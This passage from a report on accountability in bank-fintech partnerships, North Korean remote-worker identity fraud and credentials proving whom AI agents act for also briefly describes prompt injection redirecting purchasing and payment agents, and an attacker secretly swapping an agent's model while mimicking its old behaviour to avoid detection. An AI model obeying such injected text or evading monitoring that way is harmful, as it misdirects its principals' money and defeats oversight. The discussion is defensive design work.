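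The most direct response was the FDIC's *Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts*, a rule proposed in September 2024. It would apply to banks with pooled accounts from which customers can make payments. These banks would need auditable records of each owner's balance, according to *FDIC Proposes More Oversight on Custodial Deposit Accounts*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick. A bank could leave the record-keeping to a company like Synapse, but it would need continuous access to the records, daily reconciliation and an independent check every year. An executive would have to certify each year that the bank complied, according to the American Bankers Association's *ABA Banking Journal* (2024).

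Continuous access would probably have shortened the freeze. The rule might not have prevented the loss, since Synapse and Evolve had apparently found the deficit without it. The rule also leaves a gap when a customer's money is spread over several banks. The nurse's app might show $1,500 while AMG's records show $900 and Evolve's show $300. Each bank's books could balance, and she would still be $300 short. Finding the shortfall requires adding up the banks' figures and comparing the total with the app's. Accurate records also don't, by themselves, require anyone to replace missing money.

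Banks and fintech companies object mainly to the cost. Fenwick warns of higher operating costs and more compliance work for both. Davis Polk's *FDIC proposes to strengthen custodial deposit account recordkeeping in bank-fintech partnerships* (2024) criticises the lack of a size threshold, without which a bank with one small app as a partner would have the same duties as a bank with fifty. This is a good objection because much of the cost would be fixed, so small banks might drop their apps, as correspondents dropped small respondents. But a threshold would solve this, and any sensible one would still have covered the pools that Synapse managed.

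All five FDIC board members voted to put the proposal forward, although the two Republicans, including Hill, had concerns about its requirements. Hill became acting chairman in January 2025. By March the FDIC had withdrawn three other proposals but had not said what it would do with this one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Administration Outlook* (2025).

### Three hundred workshops behind one credential

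Better identity checks would not have helped the customers, because everyone already knew who Synapse, the apps and the banks were. An agent platform could fail its customers in the same way. Suppose a platform runs purchasing agents for 300 workshops. All the agents use the platform's credential, and a payments company holds the workshops' prepaid money in one account. Only the platform's ledger shows which workshop placed each order and how much money each workshop has left.

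The supplier has shipped 40 crates of bearings and been paid for 31 when the platform goes bankrupt. The credential proves that the platform sent all 40 orders, but the supplier can't tell which workshops owe it for the other nine. The workshops say they paid the platform in advance, the payments company says it followed the platform's instructions, and both claims may be true.

To avoid this, the platform could attach a code to each order that identifies the workshop and its mandate. The supplier and the payments company would each store the code with its own record of the transaction. The code needn't reveal the workshop's name, as long as an independent party holds the list of names and can release it if the platform fails. Codes would also let the supplier block a single workshop. With only the shared credential, it has to block all 300 or none, much as Evolve froze every customer at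 once.

The payments company could also keep a separate balance for each code and let the workshops look up their own. Yotta's customers saw only the balance in the app and could not tell that the banks' figures differed. A workshop that saw $5,000 on the platform and $3,500 at the payments company could complain the same day, while the platform still had employees to respond.

The workshops would then know how much they had lost, but somebody would still have to pay them back. A contract can make the platform liable, but a bankrupt platform can't pay, so the workshops would need a guarantee from an insurer or another company with assets. For small sums, it may be cheaper to let the workshops pay the supplier directly after delivery. The platform would never hold their money, though the supplier would have to trust 300 workshops to pay.

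## North Korean remote workers hired under other people's names

The companies in the Synapse case knew one another's identities, but hundreds of other American companies have unknowingly employed North Koreans. These workers, based in China, Russia and elsewhere, got remote programming jobs under American names and sent most of their pay to their government.

US sanctions bar American companies from employing North Koreans, so the workers need to use someone else's name. The Treasury estimates that they earned nearly $800 million in 2024, according to The Block's *US sanctions DPRK IT facilitators over crypto transactions in $800 million scheme* (2026). The United Nations estimates $250 million to $600 million a year, as Gerut (2025) reports in *Arizona woman in North Korean IT workers scheme sentenced to 8.5 years*.

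### Christina Chapman's laptop farm

A stranger contacted Christina Chapman online and offered her work as the American representative of a foreign company. From October 2020 to October 2023, she helped overseas workers use the stolen identities of 68 Americans to get jobs at 309 American companies and two international ones. The workers earned more than $17 million, according to the IRS statement *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025).

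Chapman helped the workers pass identity checks and sent false documents to the Department of Homeland Security. Employers shipped laptops for their new employees to her house, where she kept them running so that the workers could use them from abroad. Investigators call such a house a *laptop farm*. She also sent 49 laptops and other devices overseas, forged payroll checks, and received wages in her own bank accounts before passing the money on. Many of the jobs came through staffing firms, according to the Justice Department's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme That Illegally Generated $17 Million*, so some of the companies probably relied on another firm's vetting.

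One employer's suspicions led the FBI to a woman running a laptop farm. While reviewing its hiring, the company noticed that an employee's addresses didn't match and that he seemed to have two LinkedIn profiles, one of them superficial. In the AARP podcast episode *North Korean ‘Laptop Farm’ Scams Target American Companies*, FBI agent Joe Hooper describes what followed. Shipping records showed that the employee's equipment had gone to a house he hadn't given as his address, along with a large amount of other equipment. An employer that had sent one laptop there could not have seen this pattern. The FBI searched the house in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops, with notes showing the company and the stolen name that went with each.

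Chapman pleaded guilty to fraud, identity theft and money-laundering charges in February 2025, and in July a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. She had to forfeit $284,555.92 that was due to the workers and pay a further $176,850, the amount she had charged them in fees, which was about 1% of their earnings. She told the FBI she did not know North Korea was involved, although she had written in an email that she could go to federal prison.

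More than 70 Americans ended up with false tax liabilities. One couldn't get unemployment benefits because a North Korean worker was using that person's Social Security number, according to Gerut (2025), in *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million*.

### Other prosecutions and the sanctions

| Defendants | Identities used | Employers deceived | Money earned | Outcome |
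|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | 68 stolen | 311 | $17.1 million | 102 months in prison, July 2025 |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 80 stolen | More than 100 | More than $5 million | 108 and 92 months, April 2026 |
| Audricus Phagnasay, Jason Salazar and Alexander Travis | Their own | Not stated | About $1.28 million | Guilty pleas, November 2025 |
| Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong | His own | At least 13 | More than $970,000 | 15 months, December 2025 |
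| Erick Prince | False and stolen | More than 64 | More than $943,000 | 18 months, May 2026 |
| Matthew Knoot | One stolen | At least 4 | More than $250,000 | 18 months, May 2026 |

These cases add up to about $26 million over several years, a small fraction of the official estimates. Either most of the workers' helpers are still free or the estimates are too high.

In June 2025 the Justice Department announced that the authorities had also seized 29 financial accounts and about 200 computers in actions across 16 states. In September 2026 they raided more than 40 homes in Texas and took 187 laptops and other devices. The following month they announced charges against 14 people (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*). Prosecutors say two Americans among them helped North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies. Greig (2026) reports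 in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* that prosecutors have not said whether those two had anything to do with the Texas homes.

The Treasury sanctioned people and companies involved in the scheme three times in July and August 2025 and again in March 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The March round covered six people and two companies. One of the companies, in Vietnam, had converted about $2.5 million for a North Korean employer of IT workers, according to The Record's *US sanctions North Korea IT worker networks in Laos, Vietnam*.

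This pressure seems to have changed how the workers operate more than it has stopped them. The FBI's October notice, *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), warns that they increasingly use American helpers to get around better detection.

### Why the checks passed

Vong's case shows that an identity check achieves little when a real person willingly lends his identity. In January 2023 a man in Shenyang, China, sent a Virginia technology company a résumé in Vong's name for a job open only to US citizens. Vong attended the video interview himself and showed the chief executive his own passport and driving licence. The company hired him and assigned him to a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration, which authorised him to receive an identity card for access to government buildings and systems. For the next four months the man in China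 did the programming with Vong's credentials, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*.

The passport proved Vong's identity, a background check would have described his past, and the employer could tell where his laptop was, but it still didn't know who was typing. Heith Janke, who leads the FBI's Phoenix office, makes the same point about Chapman's victims in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Christina Chapman*. He says their logs showed an American internet address, which seemed to confirm that they had hired Americans.

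Drug tests and fingerprint checks don't solve the problem, because the person named on the application can complete them for the worker. Travis, then a serving soldier, and Salazar appeared for drug tests on the workers' behalf, according to the Justice Department, and the FBI says workers now pay Americans to submit fingerprints. In October 2026 a defence contractor pleaded guilty to helping a similar scheme. He had let others use his identity and top secret clearance to apply for almost 100 jobs, with limited success (Kapko, 2026, *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme*).

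Ordinary checks could have exposed some of these frauds. Vong had neither the degree nor the 16 years of experience that his résumé claimed, so a call to the university would probably have exposed him. A forged driving licence used in Chapman's scheme spelled "sex" as "sax". Prince's company described the workers it supplied as "certified", although he knew they were abroad and using false names, so employers could not rely on its word.

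AI seems to have helped the workers apply for and hold more jobs. According to Gerut, court documents and law enforcement describe workers using it to manage a dozen or more personas each. The Record's *Arizona woman sentenced to 8.5 years for running North Korean laptop farm* reports that they used it to write fictitious résumés and get through interviews. But in its accounts of the Chapman, Vong and Wang cases, the Justice Department describes Americans who lent names, faces and home internet connections, and attributes none of the deception to AI.

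A familiar face on a video call is weak evidence of who is calling. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) describes a separate scheme in which hackers took over people's messaging accounts, invited their contacts to fake video meetings and played secretly recorded footage of the account owners. The hackers stole more than $400 million in cryptocurrency in 18 months.

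### Three kinds of obscured principal

With a *stolen identity*, the named person does not know that someone is using their name. Knoot's employers, for example, thought they had hired "Andrew M.", a real American. An employer can discover the theft by contacting the real person through a phone number or address that the applicant did not supply.

With a *rented identity*, the named person knowingly lets someone else use their name. Contacting Vong would have achieved nothing, because he would have confirmed that he had applied for the job. Overseas workers could also buy or rent identities through a website run by Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who managed as many as 871 identities, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian Pleads Guilty in DC in Laptop Farm Scheme*. Some of these identities were stolen, so a worker who rents a name does not necessarily have its owner's help.

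The third kind is a *genuine customer who acts for someone else*. Chapman was one from her bank's point of view. She used her own accounts herself, so the bank presumably identified her correctly, but much of the money that passed through them belonged to the workers. Vong, by contrast, let someone else act in his name. Acting for others is often legal, as when a woman pays her elderly father's bills, so a bank can't treat every such customer as a criminal. It has to find out whom the customer is acting for.

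### What other evidence costs

An employer can check that the person it interviewed is the one doing the work. Robert McMillan, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter interviewed on the AARP podcast, says the North Koreans may use one person to apply, another for the interview and a third to write the code. An unannounced conversation about last week's code could expose this, though an honest programmer who is shy or has poor English might also do badly. Such a conversation would be much less intrusive than recording every employee's screen and keystrokes.

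One employer McMillan interviewed had considered his North Korean programmer a friend, and now hires only people he has had lunch with. This rule would stop someone in China using a stolen identity, but it would not have stopped Vong, who could have met the employer in person. It also excludes honest applicants who live too far away, much as de-risking excludes honest banks.

The money trail is harder to fake, because the wages must eventually reach the worker or the North Korean government. Vong sent part of his pay overseas. The Wangs moved wages through shell companies that had no employees but received millions of dollars in their accounts, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. But an employer can't follow the money past the account it pays. The bank can, though it may struggle to distinguish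 Vong from an immigrant who sends half her salary to her parents.

Links between accounts exposed Chapman and tied her to Didenko. One of Didenko's customers was unhappy with Didenko's laptop farm in Virginia and had him send a computer to Chapman's. Employers could find such links sooner if they pooled delivery addresses and bank account numbers, but this would create a database of where millions of people live and how they are paid. It would also wrongly flag flatmates who all work from home, because they share an address.

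False alarms matter because impostors are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, a staffing firm has 10,000 remote workers, and someone else is secretly doing the work of 20 of them. A warning sign that appears in 90% of these cases and 2% of honest ones would flag 18 impostors and about 200 honest workers. If the firm acted only when two independent, equally accurate signs appeared together, it would flag about 16 impostors and four honest workers.

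Firms have good reason to use what the FBI calls "identity in depth", a series of different checks throughout a person's employment. But the warning signs these checks find are rarely independent. A worker who moves in with a sick relative may trigger one alert about her delivery address and another about her location, both for the same innocent reason. The firm should ask the worker about an alert and let her answer before it cuts off her access.

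Failing to detect an impostor is also expensive. Prince and his partners cost their victims more than $1 million in audits and repairs to computer systems, on top of $943,069 in wages, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. Close monitoring is therefore easier to justify for a programmer with access to sensitive systems than for a poster designer.

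### An agent with a real person behind it

All three kinds of obscured principal could reach the supplier of bearings through an AI agent. Someone who stole the manufacturer's login could set up a purchasing agent in its name. The supplier could discover this by phoning the manufacturer on a number it already had. A phone call would not help if the owner of a small workshop had verified her identity, obtained a credential for an agent and rented the agent to a fraudster whom the supplier had blocked, because she would confirm every order. Or she might run the agent herself, mostly for her workshop, and occasionally buy for the fraudster.

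Renting out an agent could be much easier than what Vong did. He had to deceive each new employer, whereas the workshop owner might need to prove her identity only once before the agent could order from hundreds of suppliers.

A credential tied to a verified person proves that someone has accepted responsibility for the agent, but not whose instructions the agent follows. If text on a product page has redirected the agent, even its owner may not know. The credential is still useful because the supplier can sue that person and the police can question them, but the supplier may not get its money back. The Wangs' scheme cost employers at least $3 million in legal fees, repairs and other damage, and the court ordered $29,236.03 in restitution. Knoot's scheme cost more than $500,000, and he had to repay $15,100.

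The supplier can look for orders that don't fit the buyer's business, payments from a stranger's account, and unrelated buyers whose goods go to the same warehouse, though a shared warehouse may only mean that the buyers use the same shipping company. A payment network could spot links across many suppliers, but it would learn a lot about what each buyer purchases. A registry of agents could show that two agents have the same owner while identifying the owner only by a pseudonym, but this would not help if the fraudster had rented the agents from two different people.

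If the supplier can't learn who is instructing the agent, it could ask for payment in advance or a guarantee, as with the shell company Kestrel. It would still need the other evidence to avoid selling to someone under sanctions.

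## Credentials that prove whom an agent acts for

The programmer in Shenyang used Minh Vong's credentials, so the employer's logs showed only Vong. An AI agent that logs in with its user's password leaves the same kind of record. If the manufacturer gives its purchasing agent the password to its account with the supplier, the supplier can't distinguish the agent's orders from those of an employee or someone who stole the password. It also can't see any spending limit on the agent, because the password gives access to everything the account allows.

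Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% run them on shared access keys. The alternative is a credential that identifies both the agent and the person or company behind it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one from technology that websites already use.

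### Signatures and access tokens

A digital signature uses a pair of linked numbers, called keys. The manufacturer keeps one key private and publishes the other. Its software combines the private key with a message, such as "the purchasing agent may spend up to €50,000", to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If someone changes €50,000 to €90,000, the check fails, and nobody can produce a new signature without the private key.

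A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed the message. The supplier also needs to know that the key belongs to the manufacturer, so a party the supplier trusts has to confirm this. Similarly, when a browser opens a bank's website, it checks a certificate in which a recognised authority has linked the site's name to its key.

An *access token* is a piece of data that lets software use a service without the user's password. When a traveller lets a calendar app read her flight bookings, the airline gives the app a token that covers only those bookings. Many tokens work for whoever holds them, so a thief can use a stolen one until it expires or someone cancels it.

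### The three tokens

South and colleagues propose extending OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "log in with Google" buttons. Under this standard, an *OpenID provider* such as Google confirms to other websites who a user is. The proposal adds two tokens to the one that such logins already use.

| Token | Who issues it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| User's identity token | The OpenID provider | Who the user is |
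| Agent's identity token | The provider with which the user registers the agent | Which agent this is, and perhaps its abilities and known limitations |
| Delegation token | The user, who signs it | What the user allows this agent to do, and until when |

Suppose Petra Lang, the manufacturer's head of purchasing, wants to authorise the purchasing agent. She logs in with the provider, registers the agent and signs a delegation token. This token includes digital fingerprints of the two tokens that identify her and the agent, so nobody can reuse it for another user or agent. When an order arrives, the supplier checks the signatures and fingerprints, confirms that the delegation token is still valid, and compares the order with the limits.

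Someone has to write those limits in a form that the supplier's software can check. An instruction such as "Buy what line 4 needs, but nothing extravagant" may be too vague for a computer, even if a colleague would understand it. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate such instructions into fixed rules, which the user then corrects and approves. The rules should mainly restrict which accounts, files and services the agent can reach, because those restrictions still hold if someone tricks the agent. But the model can mistranslate, and a user given a long list of rules may well approve it without noticing the errors.

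Tobin South, who led this work, also edited *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect. The paper recommends access tokens with one field for the user, usually called "sub", and another for the agent, called "act". The supplier's records would then show that Lang authorised an order and that the purchasing agent placed it. If the agent starts ordering the wrong parts, the supplier can block it without locking Lang out. Agents that click through a website, as a human would, can bypass these tokens.

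### From €50,000 to €8,000

Suppose Lang's mandate allows the purchasing agent to spend up to €50,000 by 31 December. The agent finds bearings for €7,600 and authorises the payment agent to spend up to €8,000, which leaves room for delivery. The payment agent then asks to pay €9,500, because someone has added a "priority handling" fee to the invoice. The system that checks the payment should refuse it, even though €9,500 is well within Lang's original limit.

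The rule is that the authority at each step is the *intersection* of what the grantor held and what it granted, which means only what both include. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, sets this out formally. In simplified notation, if A₀ is the authority in Lang's mandate and Gᵢ is what the holder at one step grants to the next, then

Aᵢ = Aᵢ₋₁ ∩ Gᵢ

For amounts and dates, the intersection is the lower limit and the earlier deadline. For lists, it is the items that appear on both.

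| | Purchasing agent holds | Purchasing agent grants | Payment agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | €50,000 | €8,000 | €8,000 |
| Actions | Order, pay | Pay, issue refunds | Pay |
| Sellers | Nine approved suppliers | One of the nine | That one supplier |
| Deadline | 31 December | 12 December | 12 December |

The payment agent can't issue refunds, because the purchasing agent never had that power. If the purchasing agent had tried to grant €80,000, the payment agent would have received only €50,000. Nobody in the chain can end up with more authority than Lang gave, however long the chain is.

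Bans, by contrast, accumulate. If Lang forbids any agent to change a seller's bank details and then pay that seller in the same session, the ban applies to everyone further down the chain, along with any bans the purchasing agent adds.

Limits on individual agents do not cap their combined spending. If the purchasing agent grants €8,000 to each of seven payment agents, they can spend €56,000 between them, even though each grant is valid on its own. Preventing this requires a running total. Muruaga's design carries forward what agents have already spent and calculates the total in a separate system that a misled agent can't alter. Existing tokens can list every agent in a chain by placing one "act" field inside another, but Muruaga points out that this list doesn't narrow anyone's authority.

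After a refusal, the payment agent could still seek approval by sending a request to Lang's phone, and do other work while it waits. An OpenID standard already exists for this. However, South warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. It therefore makes sense to set the limits so that Lang is asked to approve only unusual payments.

### Taking authority back

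The manufacturer's ability to cancel a token depends on how the agents restrict it. The purchasing agent can ask a central server for a new token with a reduced limit. This delays every hand-over, but the server keeps a record of the tokens it issues and can reject them. With two newer formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, the agent can add restrictions to its own token and pass it on without contacting anyone.

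The second method is faster, but a cancellation may not reach everyone who holds a copy. If Lang cancels the purchasing agent's authority, the payment agent, at another company, may hold a token that still looks valid. South calls this a largely unsolved problem. The OpenID Foundation has a standard for sending such cancellations between companies, but it protects Lang only if the payments company receives the message and acts on it.

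Expiry limits the damage if the message gets lost. A 15-minute token issued at 11:50 stops working at 12:05. Software can make hundreds of payments in that time, so South also suggests limiting how often an agent can use a token. If this one allows a single payment of up to €8,000, the manufacturer can lose no more than that through it. However, the agents must keep requesting new tokens, so a short outage at the server could stop all purchasing.

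If an agent is compromised, its manufacturer has to delete the agent's identity and notify every company that has it on a list of approved agents. Cancelling the agent's current tokens isn't enough, because someone might be able to obtain new ones as long as it remains registered.

The payments company might also interpret the limits differently, since €8,000 could include or exclude tax. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent reply with a precise version of the limits, such as "one payment, at most €8,000 including tax". The purchasing agent's side would approve this before any money moves, and both companies would keep a copy. That should prevent honest misunderstandings, but the manufacturer still has to trust the payments company to enforce the limit.

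### Who has to honour the order

In law, a principal generally has to honour what it authorised its agent to do. It may also have to honour what it only appeared to authorise, if a reasonable outsider would have believed the agent was authorised. This doctrine, called *apparent authority*, spares suppliers from investigating every buyer's representative. Courts developed it for human agents, and South and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how it will apply to AI.

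A delegation token would let the supplier check the agent's authority instead of relying on appearances. This may protect the manufacturer as much as the supplier. If the token sets a limit of €8,000, a supplier that accepts an order for €9,500 will struggle to argue that the agent seemed to have permission.

American law already gives some weight to agreed checks. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, two parties can agree on a security procedure. If one party doesn't follow the procedure and so misses an error, the other may be able to avoid the effects of that error. Suppose the manufacturer's agent orders 10,000 bearings instead of 1,000, and the supplier doesn't confirm the quantity as it had agreed to do for large orders. The manufacturer might not have to pay for the extra 9,000.

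Companies can't easily avoid responsibility for what their software does. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, and lost. But the chatbot was on the airline's own website, whereas the bearings order passes through two other companies' agents.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that permission was valid. For example, Lang's signature could be genuine even if company rules barred her from committing more than €20,000. Blycha and colleagues propose a legal registry that would tie each agent to an identified person or company.

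### Proposals for naming a responsible party

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *identity binding* for verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. The paper compares this to a licence plate, which links a car to a driver through a registry. The identity could be available only to authorised parties, for instance when someone takes legal action. An agent could also be bound to an insurer that has agreed to cover some of its mistakes. If the user is a shell company such as Kestrel Automation, that link may be more useful to a supplier than the user's name.

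Finance has a standard 20-character code for companies, the legal entity identifier (LEI), which distinguishes between companies with similar names. A newer version, the *verifiable* LEI, adds digital signatures, which the manufacturer could use to prove its identity online and certify that Lang is its head of purchasing. This would fill a gap in the three-token scheme, where Lang's identity token may show who she is but not whether she can act for the company. LEI records can list a company's parent companies but don't identify the people who ultimately own it, so Kestrel could get an LEI without revealing its beneficial owner.

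*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or *A-corp*, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. It would have to name its owners in a public registry, which would also list its public keys so that a supplier could check a signature in well under a second. The agent in charge could give other agents tokens that grant limited authority, such as to make purchases of up to $100. An A-corp couldn't escape a contract by arguing that one of its agents had exceeded its authority, because the law would treat everything done with its credentials as its own act.

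This would be a clear improvement on Kestrel if the registered owners were the real owners. But someone could pay a stranger to register, just as the North Korean workers rented other people's names.

Arbel and colleagues want agents to have both a *thin* identity, which links them to a human, and a *thick* identity, which shows which AI systems are pursuing the same goals. Thick identity would let a penalty fall on the systems that caused the harm. They expect it to develop by itself. Agents need money and computing power, so those running an A-corp would share control only with agents whose goals they trusted, and A-corps that chose badly would run out of money. This is speculative, since it assumes that agents respond to losses much as companies do. The supplier can recover its money without settling this question if it can find an owner and claim assets.

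Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for A-corps, under which the owners generally lose only what they have invested. If an A-corp with €500 in the bank owed a supplier €50,000, the supplier generally couldn't recover the rest from the owners. They reply that courts can already pursue owners who underfund a company or order it to do wrong, and that lawmakers could make owners liable for more. Requiring each A-corp to hold a deposit or insurance would help suppliers more directly, because they wouldn't have to win a lawsuit against the owners first.

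### Registered agents with no known owner

The ERC-8004 standard, by contrast, lets anyone register an AI agent for a small fee without proving who they are. It defines three registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public databases that many computers maintain together. The first registry shows only the *wallet*, or blockchain account, that controls the agent. The second collects ratings, and the third is meant to hold independent checks of the agents' work. The aim is for agents to judge strangers by their record, without a central authority.

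The owner of an agent can sell its registration. Ratings belong to the registered agent, so a buyer presumably gets its good name too.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in late January to 13 May 2026. They also looked for *Sybil* reviewers, accounts that appear to belong to separate people but act together.

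| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Share of agents held by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no ratings left after removing Sybils' | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
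| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most entries were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% didn't link to a description. Across the three blockchains, 98,702 agents had a usable description, but they shared only 14,530 different texts, and the 50 most common covered 77.3% of these agents.

Some platforms register agents in bulk for their users, so duplicates and concentrated ownership don't prove fraud. One account linked to a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 registrations and passed on 6,909 of them, each to a different address. The ratings are more worrying, because groups of accounts that rate agents in concert are harder to explain innocently.

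Faking a reputation is also easy. An owner can't rate its own agent from the wallet that owns it, but it can from a second wallet. The registry sets no common scale, so a rating can be almost any number. To move an agent's average from *m* to *t* when it has *n* ratings, an attacker needs one rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

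An attacker doesn't need such an extreme number to improve a score. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that one rating at the top of the usual scale is enough to lift the median rated agent above 90 on each of the three blockchains. It also reports that more than 98% of ratings have neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, so a reader can't tell whether the reviewer ever used the agent.

The standard's designers anticipated some of this. They warn against averaging all the ratings and expect users to rely only on reviewers they trust. Xiong and colleagues reply that the system for rating reviewers doesn't exist yet. *AgentValve* proposes limiting how much trust can flow from honest agents to any group of accounts, so that an attacker would gain nothing by adding more fake accounts to the group.

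These figures come from the first three and a half months, and the registries may improve. Gong cites a second early study that also found many registrations but little activity. The registries have grown, and *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 386,665 identities on 26 networks, including 238,206 on BNB Smart Chain. But a supplier has little reason for now to trust a high score in these registries, and no obvious person to sue if the agent cheats.

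### What a valid chain does not prove

The manufacturer could be buying for someone the supplier has blocked even if every signature in the bearings order is valid, the manufacturer has a verifiable LEI, and the amount is below €8,000. A workshop owner who rents out her agent can also sign a valid delegation token. The agent's identity token may contain false statements about how its operator tests and monitors it, just as Danske's questionnaires contained false statements about its Estonian branch.

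Valid signatures also don't rule out a secret change of model since the last order. To detect one, *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes combining a fingerprint of the model with a record of the agent's usual behaviour, so that a sudden change would raise an alarm. But an honest update could also raise the alarm, and a careful attacker might keep the new model's behaviour close to the old one's until a large order arrives.

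Prompt injection also leaves the chain intact, so every token remains valid even if hidden text causes the payment agent to send €7,900 to a fraudster. The limits in the table above would stop this payment because they allow only one seller. A mandate that limited the amount but not the seller would let it through. How carefully Lang wrote the limits therefore matters at least as much as the strength of the signatures.

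### Privacy and selective disclosure

A record that ties every action to a principal can also expose the principal's business. In the three-token scheme, the OpenID provider takes part in each login, so it could see every supplier the manufacturer uses and how often. A competitor would value this information. The loss of privacy could be much worse for a person whose agent books medical appointments.

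South and colleagues suggest *verifiable credentials* as a remedy. An issuer signs a set of facts, and the holder chooses which of them to show. The recipient can still check the signature on the facts it sees. This *selective disclosure* would let Lang prove that she is an authorised buyer without giving her date of birth or home address.

A related technique, the zero-knowledge proof, can show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The purchasing agent could prove that its mandate covers an €8,000 order without revealing that the limit is €50,000. This would help it negotiate, because a supplier that knew the limit might raise its price. The agent could also use a different pseudonym with each supplier so suppliers couldn't combine their records.

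However, some checks require the buyer's real name. A supplier can't compare a pseudonym with a sanctions list, and fraud is harder to spot if a buyer uses a different pseudonym with each supplier. A trusted intermediary could hold the names, do the screening and reveal a buyer's identity if there were a legal claim. The supplier would then have to rely on the intermediary's checks, much as a correspondent bank relies on its respondent's. That seems reasonable for a box of bearings, but less so for goods with military uses.

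Verifiable credentials also lack some of the well-tested software that OpenID Connect has for renewing and cancelling tokens. South and colleagues therefore expect many organisations to combine the two.

### Where the standards stand

The supplier can't yet buy a standard product that checks the whole chain. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, drafts and guidance documents and rated only one, SPIFFE, as ready to use. SPIFFE identifies running software but doesn't cover what that software is allowed to do. It also works best inside one organisation, because it relies on control of the computers involved.

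The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was at an early stage in its work on AI agents. Its cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper on agent identity that listed five areas of work but gave no instructions for implementing them. In February 2026 its AI centre, CAISI, began a separate initiative on standards for agents.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, had a draft called AIMS that combines existing standards into a system for agents. Individual contributors had submitted the draft, and its security sections were unfinished. Another IETF proposal, Web Bot Auth, lets an agent's operator sign the agent's requests to websites. The card networks have taken up this approach. The signature shows which operator sent the agent, but not whether Lang approved the order.

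Companies such as Microsoft and Okta have developed their own identity systems for agents, but South reports that these work together only to a limited extent. The manufacturer and the payments company can agree on one format by contract, but a supplier with 200 customers might have to support a dozen. If it accepted only the two or three most common ones, it would turn away the workshop that runs its own agent, even if the workshop had written its mandate carefully.

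## The card networks' schemes for recognising agents

Visa and Mastercard have a better chance than most companies of getting suppliers to accept one format, because so many suppliers already take their cards. Visa says more than 175 million places accept its cards, and its product chief argues that they can't all build a separate connection for every AI company (Forestell, 2025, in *From bot to buyer*).

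Online shops have spent years learning to block visitors that don't behave like humans, because these may be programs that copy prices or test stolen card numbers. A genuine purchasing agent can look much like one of these programs. Suppose the supplier of bearings has an online shop that takes cards, and Petra Lang's purchasing agent visits it. The shop has to distinguish this agent from its other automated visitors.

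### Signed web requests

To load a web page, software sends the website a short message called a request. Most requests include the name of the software that sent them, but anyone can write a false name. The sender's internet address is also weak evidence of who sent the request, because many companies rent computers from the same cloud providers.

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, proposed a standard called Web Bot Auth in 2025. It adds a digital signature to each request. An IETF working group has taken up the proposal, and *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft. The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a fixed web address. Each request includes this address, a fingerprint of the key, the signature and its expiry time. The website fetches the keys, finds the one that matches the fingerprint and uses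 it to check the signature. It can keep a copy of the keys for later visits.

The website can then recognise an agent it has dealt with before. Meunier and Major acknowledge that the signature doesn't show who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad record can also abandon its web address and start again at a new one.

A signature under this standard may cover only the website's name. Anyone who copied it could use it to request any page on the site until it expired. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Operators can reduce this risk by signing the page's address as well. They can also sign a fingerprint of the request's contents, such as a completed order form, but the draft does not require this.

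### From Visa's approval to the checkout

Visa developed its Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare and launched it in October 2025 (Visa, 2025). The protocol builds on Web Bot Auth, adding Visa's approval of the agent and information about the customer and the payment.

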